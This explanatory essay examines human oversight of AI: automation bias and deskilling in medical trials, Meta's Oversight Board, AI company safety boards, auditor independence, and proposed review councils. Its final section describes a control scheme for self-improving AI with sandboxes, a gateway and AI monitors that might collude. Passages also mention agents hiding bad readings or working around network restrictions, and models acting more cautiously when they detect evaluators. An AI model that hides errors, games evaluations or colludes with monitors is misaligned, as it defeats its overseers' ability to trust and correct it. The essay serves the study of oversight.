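In two newer experiments, experience gave much better protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, some with a misleading estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77 per cent of cases with sound estimates and 45 per cent with misleading ones. Residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging scored 91 and 89 per cent. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists on false alarms about aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. The three least experienced rated 63 per cent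 of these spots as certainly normal without AI, but only 23 per cent with the false alarms. The three most experienced gave that rating to 63 per cent both times.

These studies are too small to be conclusive, but their results may differ because they measured different kinds of experience. The advanced residents had trained in the specific task they were doing, whereas a doctor with 11 years in general practice may have spent little of that time examining eardrums. If so, someone who oversees an AI research system needs practice in the kind of analysis it does, and general scientific seniority will not be enough.

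A course on AI is not enough to stop doctors from being misled by its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much the course helped.

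Simply telling reviewers to be more suspicious can also cause errors. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a gullet condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and got the diagnosis wrong in 16 per cent of cases.

### Cancers that the AI did not flag

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people search less carefully where the software has marked nothing.

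This matters for any council that has an AI auditor read every execution record and flag the suspicious ones for human review. Checking a sample of the records the auditor cleared is meant to reveal what it misses, but reviewers may look less carefully if they know the records were cleared. The council could mix flagged and cleared records and hide the auditor's verdict until the reviewer has finished.

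### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Automation bias affects what people do while they have a machine's advice, but using that advice may also make them worse at working without it. The main evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious.

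In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

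However, this comparison doesn't prove that the doctors had lost skill. It had no group of doctors who never got the AI, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed, such as the season, the workload or the mix of patients. The patient mix would have had to change a lot to explain the decline, though. In a later Norwegian study, doctors found polyps in 56 per cent of patients being followed up for earlier polyps or cancer and in 30 per cent of those with symptoms. At those rates, the share of follow-up patients would have to drop by about 22 percentage points to lower overall detection by six points. Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for several factors and still found a decline. But even a real decline could reflect reduced attention more than lost skill, if doctors used to the boxes searched less thoroughly without them.

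The Norwegian study, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues' *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate was 32 per cent before AI, 40 per cent with it and 36 per cent afterwards, but the before and after rates were practically the same once adjusted for differences between patients. Among the experienced doctors, the rate stayed between 27 and 28 per cent throughout.

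Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the second period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people work unaided again. That would be more reassuring for doctors than for someone overseeing an AI system that runs every day.

The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. And the AI hadn't improved these doctors' detection, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it.

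### A screening trial that went well

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening called MASAI. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

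Sánchez gives the main results:

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, close to the 45 per cent expected from a design that gives nine in ten mammograms to one reader instead of two.

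The cancers that appear between screenings matter most because they include those the readers missed. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI arm was not meaningfully worse, and it did. For every 100,000 women, screening with AI found about 140 more cancers, but only about 21 fewer appeared before the next screening. The next screening would probably have caught some of the other extra cancers, and some may never have harmed the woman. The trial didn't measure deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis.

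Several features of the task help explain the success. Readers only had to judge whether an image showed signs of cancer. Biopsies and later diagnoses showed who had cancer, so the researchers could find out what both arms had missed. A radiologist can check a marked spot in seconds. The AI mainly determined which mammograms got a second reader, and a person still read every mammogram.

Open-ended diagnosis lacks most of these features, and AI has helped less there. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that the doctors couldn't easily tell when to accept the model's answer because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, though this explanation is untested.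 Judging whether an AI research system has drawn the right conclusion from its experiments is much more like diagnosing a complex case than checking a spot on a mammogram.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because AI agents erode the abilities their supervisors need. They build on an irony of automation described by Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, in which operators lose skill and awareness as a machine takes over more of their work, and are least prepared when they most need to step in.

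Agents add a lot of material to review. An agent's supervisor is often also its user, who wants the result and has to approve step after step to get it. After enough routine approvals, people stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that developers will train agents on approvals as a sign of success, which would favour agents whose plans are confident and easy to skim and make reviewers even less careful. They haven't measured this effect.

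They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its supervisor has to keep track of a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect overload, but an overloaded person may still have the skill to do the work. The claim that skill fades needs separate evidence, and the most direct evidence so far, from colonoscopy, is mixed.

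The argument may be stronger for the next generation of clinicians. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, suggests that we may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians trained before AI was everywhere, while later ones may have to supervise work they never learned to do. The radiologists in MASAI had presumably learned by reading very large numbers of mammograms. A programme that cuts readings by 44 per cent also cuts new radiologists' practice, and the trial was not designed to measure the effect on them. AI companies that hire fewer junior engineers run a similar risk.

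There is some evidence on the other side. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than those who had learned without it. But the study covered only six doctors and relied on existing records. It will take years to find out whether people who have always worked with AI can catch its mistakes.

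### Remedies for inattentive reviewers

The easiest remedy is to have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses on their own and then saw the AI's. They corrected 384 errors and changed only 46 correct answers to wrong ones. The study had no group that saw the AI's diagnoses first, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

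Judging first is not a complete remedy, because Hedman and colleagues' participants also judged first and still gave up more than half of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. They answered from scratch the second time and may not have remembered their first answers. A council could keep the reviewer's first judgement on the screen and ask for a reason whenever the reviewer changes it.

Warnings about particular answers also helped doctors in a trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained doctors, who diagnosed six cases with access to ChatGPT's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three models from other companies or model families had rated each suggestion. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage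 points higher than the rest. The test was probably easier than real life, where an error that all the models tend to make would get a green light. People had inserted the errors in the trial, so the other models had no particular reason to share them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose other remedies, including rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting anyone approve work if they benefit from the approval. They would also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. In Marta's rust laboratory, a colleague could remove four bad readings from one report and see whether she asks about them. A reviewer who misses a planted error may need a break or more training.

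Planted errors can quickly reveal that a reviewer has lapsed, but it takes many of them to measure the reviewer's ability. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. At one planted error in every 50 items, the reviewer would have to read 1,000 items for even that rough estimate. Somebody also has to remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

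Regular practice without AI should preserve skill, and it lets an organisation see whether skill is declining. In medicine, it may harm patients. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 32 per cent of examinations without AI and 40 per cent with it, so some patients would lose a useful check. In research, it mostly takes time. A scientist could analyse one dataset a month by hand and compare the result with the agent's. A comparison like this gave Robin's developers two very different figures for the same drug. Mitchell and colleagues draw these ideas from work in other fields, and neither planted errors nor unaided practice has yet been properly tested with people who supervise AI agents.

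### Would a group do better?

No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether a group resists wrong AI advice better than one person. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes teams with distributed roles in its framework for oversight, but mostly as something to design and evaluate. A group could help because one member may know what the others don't. Its members could also feel less responsible, each assuming that someone else has read the log. Assigning every part of the record to a named member would make that less likely.

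How the group decides may matter as much as its size. Suppose three doctors look at one of the eardrums with wrong AI advice, and each independently has a 25 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least two are right is only 16 per cent, so a majority vote does worse than a single doctor. But the chance that at least one is right is 58 per cent. A council that looks again whenever any member objects would therefore catch many more errors than one that votes, but it would also raise more false alarms. In practice the gain would be smaller, because doctors tend to misread the same pictures.

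Seeing the same advice also makes people agree more. In Hedman and colleagues' experiment, agreement between participants rose from 0.39 to 0.60 with the AI, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. A panel's unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it appears if all its members have read the same AI verdict.

Breast screening has a practical answer to automation bias. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting can settle disagreements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI served as a third reader and the two radiologists didn't see its results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional double reading. The study didn't test automation bias directly, but a council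 could easily copy the procedure by collecting written judgements from its members and the AI before any discussion.

A group with access to pooled results can also detect failures that no individual could. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked its warnings against the records of 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time learns that some are wrong but cannot count the cases the program missed.

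## Meta's Oversight Board and the safety boards of AI companies

Ethics boards and biosafety committees get their power from law or from the agencies that fund research. Technology companies rarely have to set up such bodies, so a company that creates a council mostly decides what the council may see and stop. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board more power than most companies give their councils. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, and some of the board's members think AI companies should learn from its example.

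### How Meta's board works

Meta announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when critics were attacking the company for leaving hate speech online and for removing legitimate posts. The board selected its first cases in October 2020. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other founding members with them. The board now selects new members, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. The board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, reports 21 members, all serving fixed terms.

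Meta also funds the board through the trust and can't take back a payment over a decision it dislikes. PC Gamer put Meta's funding at $280 million over five years. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that in 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for another three years, and in May added an undisclosed amount to cover the period through 2028. The trust protects members from punishment for any one ruling, but Meta could still let the money run out if it grew tired of the board.

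Users who have already appealed to Meta without success can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer difficult cases. The board chooses which cases to hear. A panel of members usually drafts the decision, and a majority of the full board has to approve it. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of decision, all of which bind Meta. A standard decision is an in-depth review, a summary decision covers a case in which Meta reversed its own decision after the board selected the case, and an expedited decision is for emergencies and is normally issued within 30 days.

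The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and software. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, but it may reject it.

### From one post to millions

Gizmodo reported that the board received more than a million appeals in 2022 and published 12 decisions, or about one for every 80,000 appeals. It overturned Meta's decision in nine of the 12. The board looks for difficult cases, so this rate can't be applied to Meta's decisions as a whole. In another 32 cases that the board was considering, Meta concluded that its original decision had been a mistake.

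The board now takes more cases, and by mid-June its case numbers for 2026 had reached 47. At that rate, it will take about 100 this year. The board costs $30 million a year, or about $300,000 a case, which is far too expensive for correcting Meta's mistakes one at a time. It therefore uses single cases to find faults that affect many people.

In 2022, for example, the board took up a case about a cartoon depicting police violence in Colombia. A reviewer had wrongly decided that the cartoon broke the rules, and Meta had added it to a bank of banned images, so software removed it automatically whenever anyone posted it. Restoring one copy would have helped only one user, so the board also recommended that Meta quickly recheck any banned image if users often win appeals over its removal. Meta then built a way to detect such images. The selection by test scores in the PNAS audit was a similar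 fault, because one flaw in a shared component affected everything the system produced.

Another recommendation concerned the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr". Meta's rules treated the word as praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone the company considered dangerous, and it led to more removals than any other word. After Meta relaxed the rule, the board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5 per cent. News events may also have contributed to the rise.

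The changes the board asks for can take a long time. It asked for a crisis protocol in its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension, and Meta created one in August 2022. In 2023 it asked for a framework to judge Meta's handling of elections, and Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had one.

How often Meta follows the Oversight Board's advice depends on what counts as following it. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the figure at 74 per cent of 317 recommendations, but this includes work in progress and things that Meta says it was already doing. The board's five-year report says that Meta has "implemented" 75 per cent of more than 300, without that qualification. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80 per cent as the share that the company has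 committed to implementing or to exploring the feasibility of implementing. The share of recommendations that have changed what Meta does is probably well below all three percentages.

A percentage also gives equal weight to a clearer notification and a new speech policy. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on insults to gay people and women, and said it would stop scanning proactively for less severe violations. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the board responded in April with 17 recommendations. By then the new rules were in force, and the board had no power to suspend them.

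Meta obeys the Oversight Board's orders and has fixed some of its software on the board's advice. A critic speaking alongside one of the board's co-chairs at a public event therefore went too far in calling it "merely a bit of PR spin", but had a point about the limits of its power. The board acknowledges that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like, and in five years no other social media company has joined it or set up an equivalent.

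### What AI companies could copy

In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), Suzanne Nossel, a lawyer and human rights advocate who sits on the board, draws on that experience to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An AI company could bind itself similarly by giving an outside body powers that the company can't take back when a release date approaches. Meta can't take back the money it has already paid into its irrevocable trust. Its promise to answer the board's recommendations binds it less, because it can reject them.

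Nossel had already criticised Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she objected that it was "about vibes, not rights". Anthropic wrote the document, interprets it and judges whether its models follow it. An outside body could at least take over judging the models' compliance.

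Two other members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), ask in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* whether AI companies will learn the lessons of social media before or after a disaster. The board's own list of lessons includes legal independence, secure funding, checks on whether the company keeps its promises, and early involvement in product design. The checks seem especially worth copying. The board's data team uses its own method to track what Meta does and asks the company for proof, so the board doesn't have to take Meta's word for what it has implemented.

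Meta's Oversight Board learns about problems from users, a weakness that matters more in AI. Users know when a post has disappeared, but nobody outside an AI company knows when an agent drops four bad readings or works around a restriction on an internal network. Instead of appeals, an AI oversight body would need reviews triggered automatically, for example by every new frontier model and every incident above a fixed level of severity.

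A ruling on one experiment would also be less useful as precedent for the next, unless both share a fault in the system's design. By contrast, a ruling on a banned cartoon can apply to every copy because the copies are identical.

### Who can stop an AI company?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a body with some responsibility for safety, though these bodies differ in almost everything else.

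OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks the strongest on paper. It belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and the foundation's board appoints it. OpenAI's managers brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

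It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever halted anything. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025, saying that its proceedings were confidential. An article in Just Security criticizes the committee for not preventing OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. But the committee may have demanded changes to those features, or it may never have discussed them. Because its decisions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it privately demands changes or approves everything.

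OpenAI's experience shows that a board's formal power can fail when the board uses it. On 17 November 2023 its directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that public-interest teams inside AI companies will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. The OpenAI episode suggests that legal independence may not be enough if the staff side with management.

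Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. Anthropic has said that the trustees get advance notice of certain major actions, but it has not published the trust agreement, so the exact limits of these rights are unclear.

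The trust's four seats give it a narrow majority on the board, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of them was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. Until the trustees filled the seat, management could therefore win a vote that split along those lines.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the structure in the October filing, the trust still elects most of the board, while a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing created five classes of common stock,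 only one of which was for sale. New investors therefore have little chance of voting out the trust's directors. The founders' power over the trust is harder to assess, because the trust agreement presumably lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, as loops points out, and it would matter a great deal whether the founders' new votes count towards that majority.

The first real test may come when safety and the share price conflict. Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it loses billions, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) also expects the public offering to put more pressure on the company's structure. The trust is not publicly known to have blocked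 anything. Anthropic's chief executive announced the 14-day wait for new models, and nothing suggests that the trustees demanded it.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. It has described a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by senior managers, that reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that focuses on extreme risks. Under the company's safety framework, these councils can be among the bodies that approve its response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Council members presumably see more of the research than any outsider could, but they work for the company whose projects they judge.

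| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can block | Publicly known blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Its members and trustees | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Meta's decision on a post or other single case | Many |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Briefings on safety evaluations | A model release | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Advance notice of certain major actions | Some company decisions, and others through the directors it elects | None |
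| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Management | Internal research and risk assessments | Projects and plans that need their approval | None |

Meta's Oversight Board is the only one of the four bodies with a public record of overruling its company, but it has no say over Meta's products as a whole. The other three deal with much larger decisions, but the public cannot check how effective they are.

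### Two boards that companies could ignore

Google's experience in 2019 shows how easily a company can dissolve a purely advisory council. On 26 March the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

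Google alone chose the council's members, so staff who disliked a choice could only protest afterwards. The members had no protected terms or funding, and Google could drop them once they became embarrassing. A trust like the Oversight Board's would have made it harder to abolish the council in a week, but it would not have made staff accept the council.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive announced a far more ambitious plan to put such drones in schools, despite the board's objections.

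Axon paused the project on 5 June after heavy public criticism, but nine board members resigned anyway. They had slowed the company down by speaking publicly, though it's impossible to know how much of the pressure came from them. Board members can also carry out a threat to resign only once. Those who leave take their knowledge of the company with them, and their replacements will know that the company has ignored its board's advice before.

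The two cases suggest that an advisory board can be quite useful while management wants advice, as one was on face recognition. It offers much less protection when people most want a check, which is when a chief executive is sure that a risky project is right.

### Six companies look for auditors

The US government is now asking AI companies to combine internal oversight with outside checks. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

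The accord's first deadline is 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by then each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent committee of their boards meet by that date to review compliance.

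No deadline applies to the auditors' work itself. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor a narrow task and still keep its promise. The committee that meets in January may then have no audit to read, since the auditor would have had only a month to work.

It's also unclear who counts as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls this kind of gap a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Another auditor, in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), wants rules that stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that stand to gain from accreditation rules, but their worry is reasonable. The fee-charging ethics boards that approve drug trials face the same pressure.

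AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* extends this criticism to a popular reform, in which the government would license private verification organisations and developers would choose among them. The article recommends requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk. This should work fairly well for harms that happen often enough for an insurer to price them. It is less convincing for a catastrophe, which could cost more than the insurer owns, leaving others to bear most of the loss.

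California has gone further than the White House by passing a law, Senate Bill 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

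### Too few people who are both qualified and independent

Good auditors are scarce partly because an audit needs many kinds of expertise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must match every role on the development team. He also warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. Auditors mainly need access to the people who can explain the documents.

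METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks. At that rate, assessing all six companies once a quarter would take about 14 people working full time all year. METR examined only how fast AI was speeding up research, and an audit covering ten questions of similar difficulty would take about 140 people. The AI companies would also like to hire most of these people.

The people who already do this work tend to know each other. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says it takes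 no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

People also move between the two sides. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR. *Trust but Verify* had a writer who now works at Anthropic and an adviser who now works at OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone's judgement was biased, and the companies argue that experience at a frontier lab makes people well suited to evaluating models. A strict rule against such ties would also leave very few candidates.

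### Access or independence?

Insiders can easily ask a colleague why an experiment looks odd, but their careers depend on the company and they often own shares in it. Outsiders can criticise it more freely but may not know what to ask for. Anthropic's plan to place outside evaluators inside the company could provide some of both advantages. However, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects evaluators who have a desk and go to staff drinks to become reluctant to criticise their friends.

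Short postings would reduce this risk. An evaluator who moved to a different company after three months would have less time to become part of the team, but would also spend much of each posting learning how the company works. Paying evaluators from a common fund seems a better place to start, because they would keep their access and no single company could threaten to withdraw their fee.

Outsiders also have an advantage unrelated to their motives. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be, and that they tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but a company's own testers may therefore see slightly better behaviour than its customers do. Evaluators could run part of every test posing as ordinary users, and probably should even when they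 work from the company's office.

The freedom to publish is harder to arrange. Anthropic's chief executive has said the company could redact sensitive or proprietary information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial anyway. Someone who works for neither the company nor the evaluator should settle disputes about what is sensitive. A retired judge or a government official with a security clearance could do it.

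An outside auditor can't stop a model, even if it publishes everything it finds. OpenAI's committee can, but it doesn't have to explain its decisions. Companies could connect the two by borrowing a rule from Meta. If an outside auditor recommended a halt, the body with the power to order one would have to reply publicly, within days rather than Meta's 60, and explain any refusal. The company would still make the final decision, as the sponsor of a drug trial does, but it couldn't quietly ignore the warning. An external panel that could freeze research by itself would be a stronger check, but none of the six companies has promised one in the accord.

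## Proposals for a council over AI research

Two published designs describe in detail a possible council over AI research. In 2019 Sara Jordan, who then led a centre for public administration at Virginia Tech, designed a committee that would approve AI research before it starts. In December 2026 three authors from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed an outside panel that could keep an AI company's automated research paused until the panel was satisfied.

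### A biosafety committee for AI

Jordan (2019) complained in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that many people had called for AI review boards but had said little about how to design one. She compared the committees that oversee research on people, animals and engineered genes, and chose the last of these, biosafety committees, as the best model because they deal with the most uncertain science.

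Each institution would have a committee of at least seven people with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one from outside the institution. The institution would register the committee with a government agency and name an official responsible for it. As AI systems became more capable, one member would speak for them, much as vets speak for laboratory animals.

The committee would judge only the harm a project might do to people, animals, the environment or national security. It would not assess the project's methods or the value of AI research in general. This keeps the job manageable, but the committee would not look for flaws of method such as the selection by test scores in the PNAS audit.

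Researchers would fill in a form describing the system, the people who would interact with it, the expected risks, its network connections and any ties to industry. They would also declare whether the work could have military or other harmful uses. The project's risk group would then largely determine the level of review:

| Risk group | Possible harm | Jordan's example | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
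| 1 | None to welfare or decision-making | Game software that adapts to the player | Notify the committee |
| 2 | Limited, if nobody takes precautions in time | Diagnostic software that leaves doctors worse at diagnosing without it | Committee approval |
| 3 | Significant | AI that bonds emotionally with people, as in the film *AI* | Committee, with federal advice or review |
| 4 | Irreparable, with countermeasures a long way off | A superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control | Committee and federal review |

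Teaching demonstrations on isolated systems and buying a commercial AI product to study it would both be exempt. A federal committee would handle the riskiest projects, as an NIH advisory committee did for gene research until 2019. Jordan doubted that one national body could review everything, because the number of projects might overwhelm it.

She wanted fixed risk groups partly because ethics boards can treat the same study very differently, as those at the 43 veterans' clinics did. But two committees could still disagree about whether harm is "limited" or "significant". Her scheme also spreads group 3 projects across three levels of review, depending on where researchers test the system and on whom.

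AI research systems are hard to place in these groups. The AI Scientist's experiments affect nobody outside the computer, so they would probably belong in group 1. A system that helps build its own successor might start in group 1 and end up in group 4. The groups are mostly based on what a finished system does to people, which is a poor guide to how much of its own research the system directs.

Jordan's design has not become part of US research rules. It would be expensive to staff. She counted 1,362 registered biosafety committees in 2019, and the same number of AI committees would have at least 9,500 seats to fill. A university committee would also have no authority over automated research inside companies such as Anthropic.

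### A panel for automated AI development

The newer design is for those companies. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, argue that safety rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance rest on the assumptions that people can understand the work, that they can keep up with it, and that someone can be held to account. They think recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes itself or builds its successor without human involvement, would undermine all three.

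In the proposed structure, the AI model that does the research works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and can act on the outside world only through a single gateway. The gateway, which is not an AI model, permits only operations that people have approved in advance, records every action and can stop any of them immediately. The record's format would reveal any tampering, and a copy goes outside the company.

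Before each project, human researchers sort the actions they expect the research model to take into risk tiers. Suppose the project is to make training cheaper. Trying 200 settings on a small test model would be routine, so the research model could do it at full speed. Changing the training process for the company's next model, or the tests the company will use to judge it, would be much harder to reverse. For actions like these, people would have to read and approve a written case.

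Two AI monitors watch the research model. One comes from the same provider and checks every action before it happens. Ginns and colleagues think only a model of similar ability could keep up, but such a model might share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. A monitor from a different provider therefore has to approve every non-routine action and check a sample of the routine ones.

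This outside monitor reports to an independent review panel rather than to the developer. The panel reports to a government body and can do so without going through the company's board. The monitoring board in the AstraZeneca dispute could similarly bypass the sponsor.

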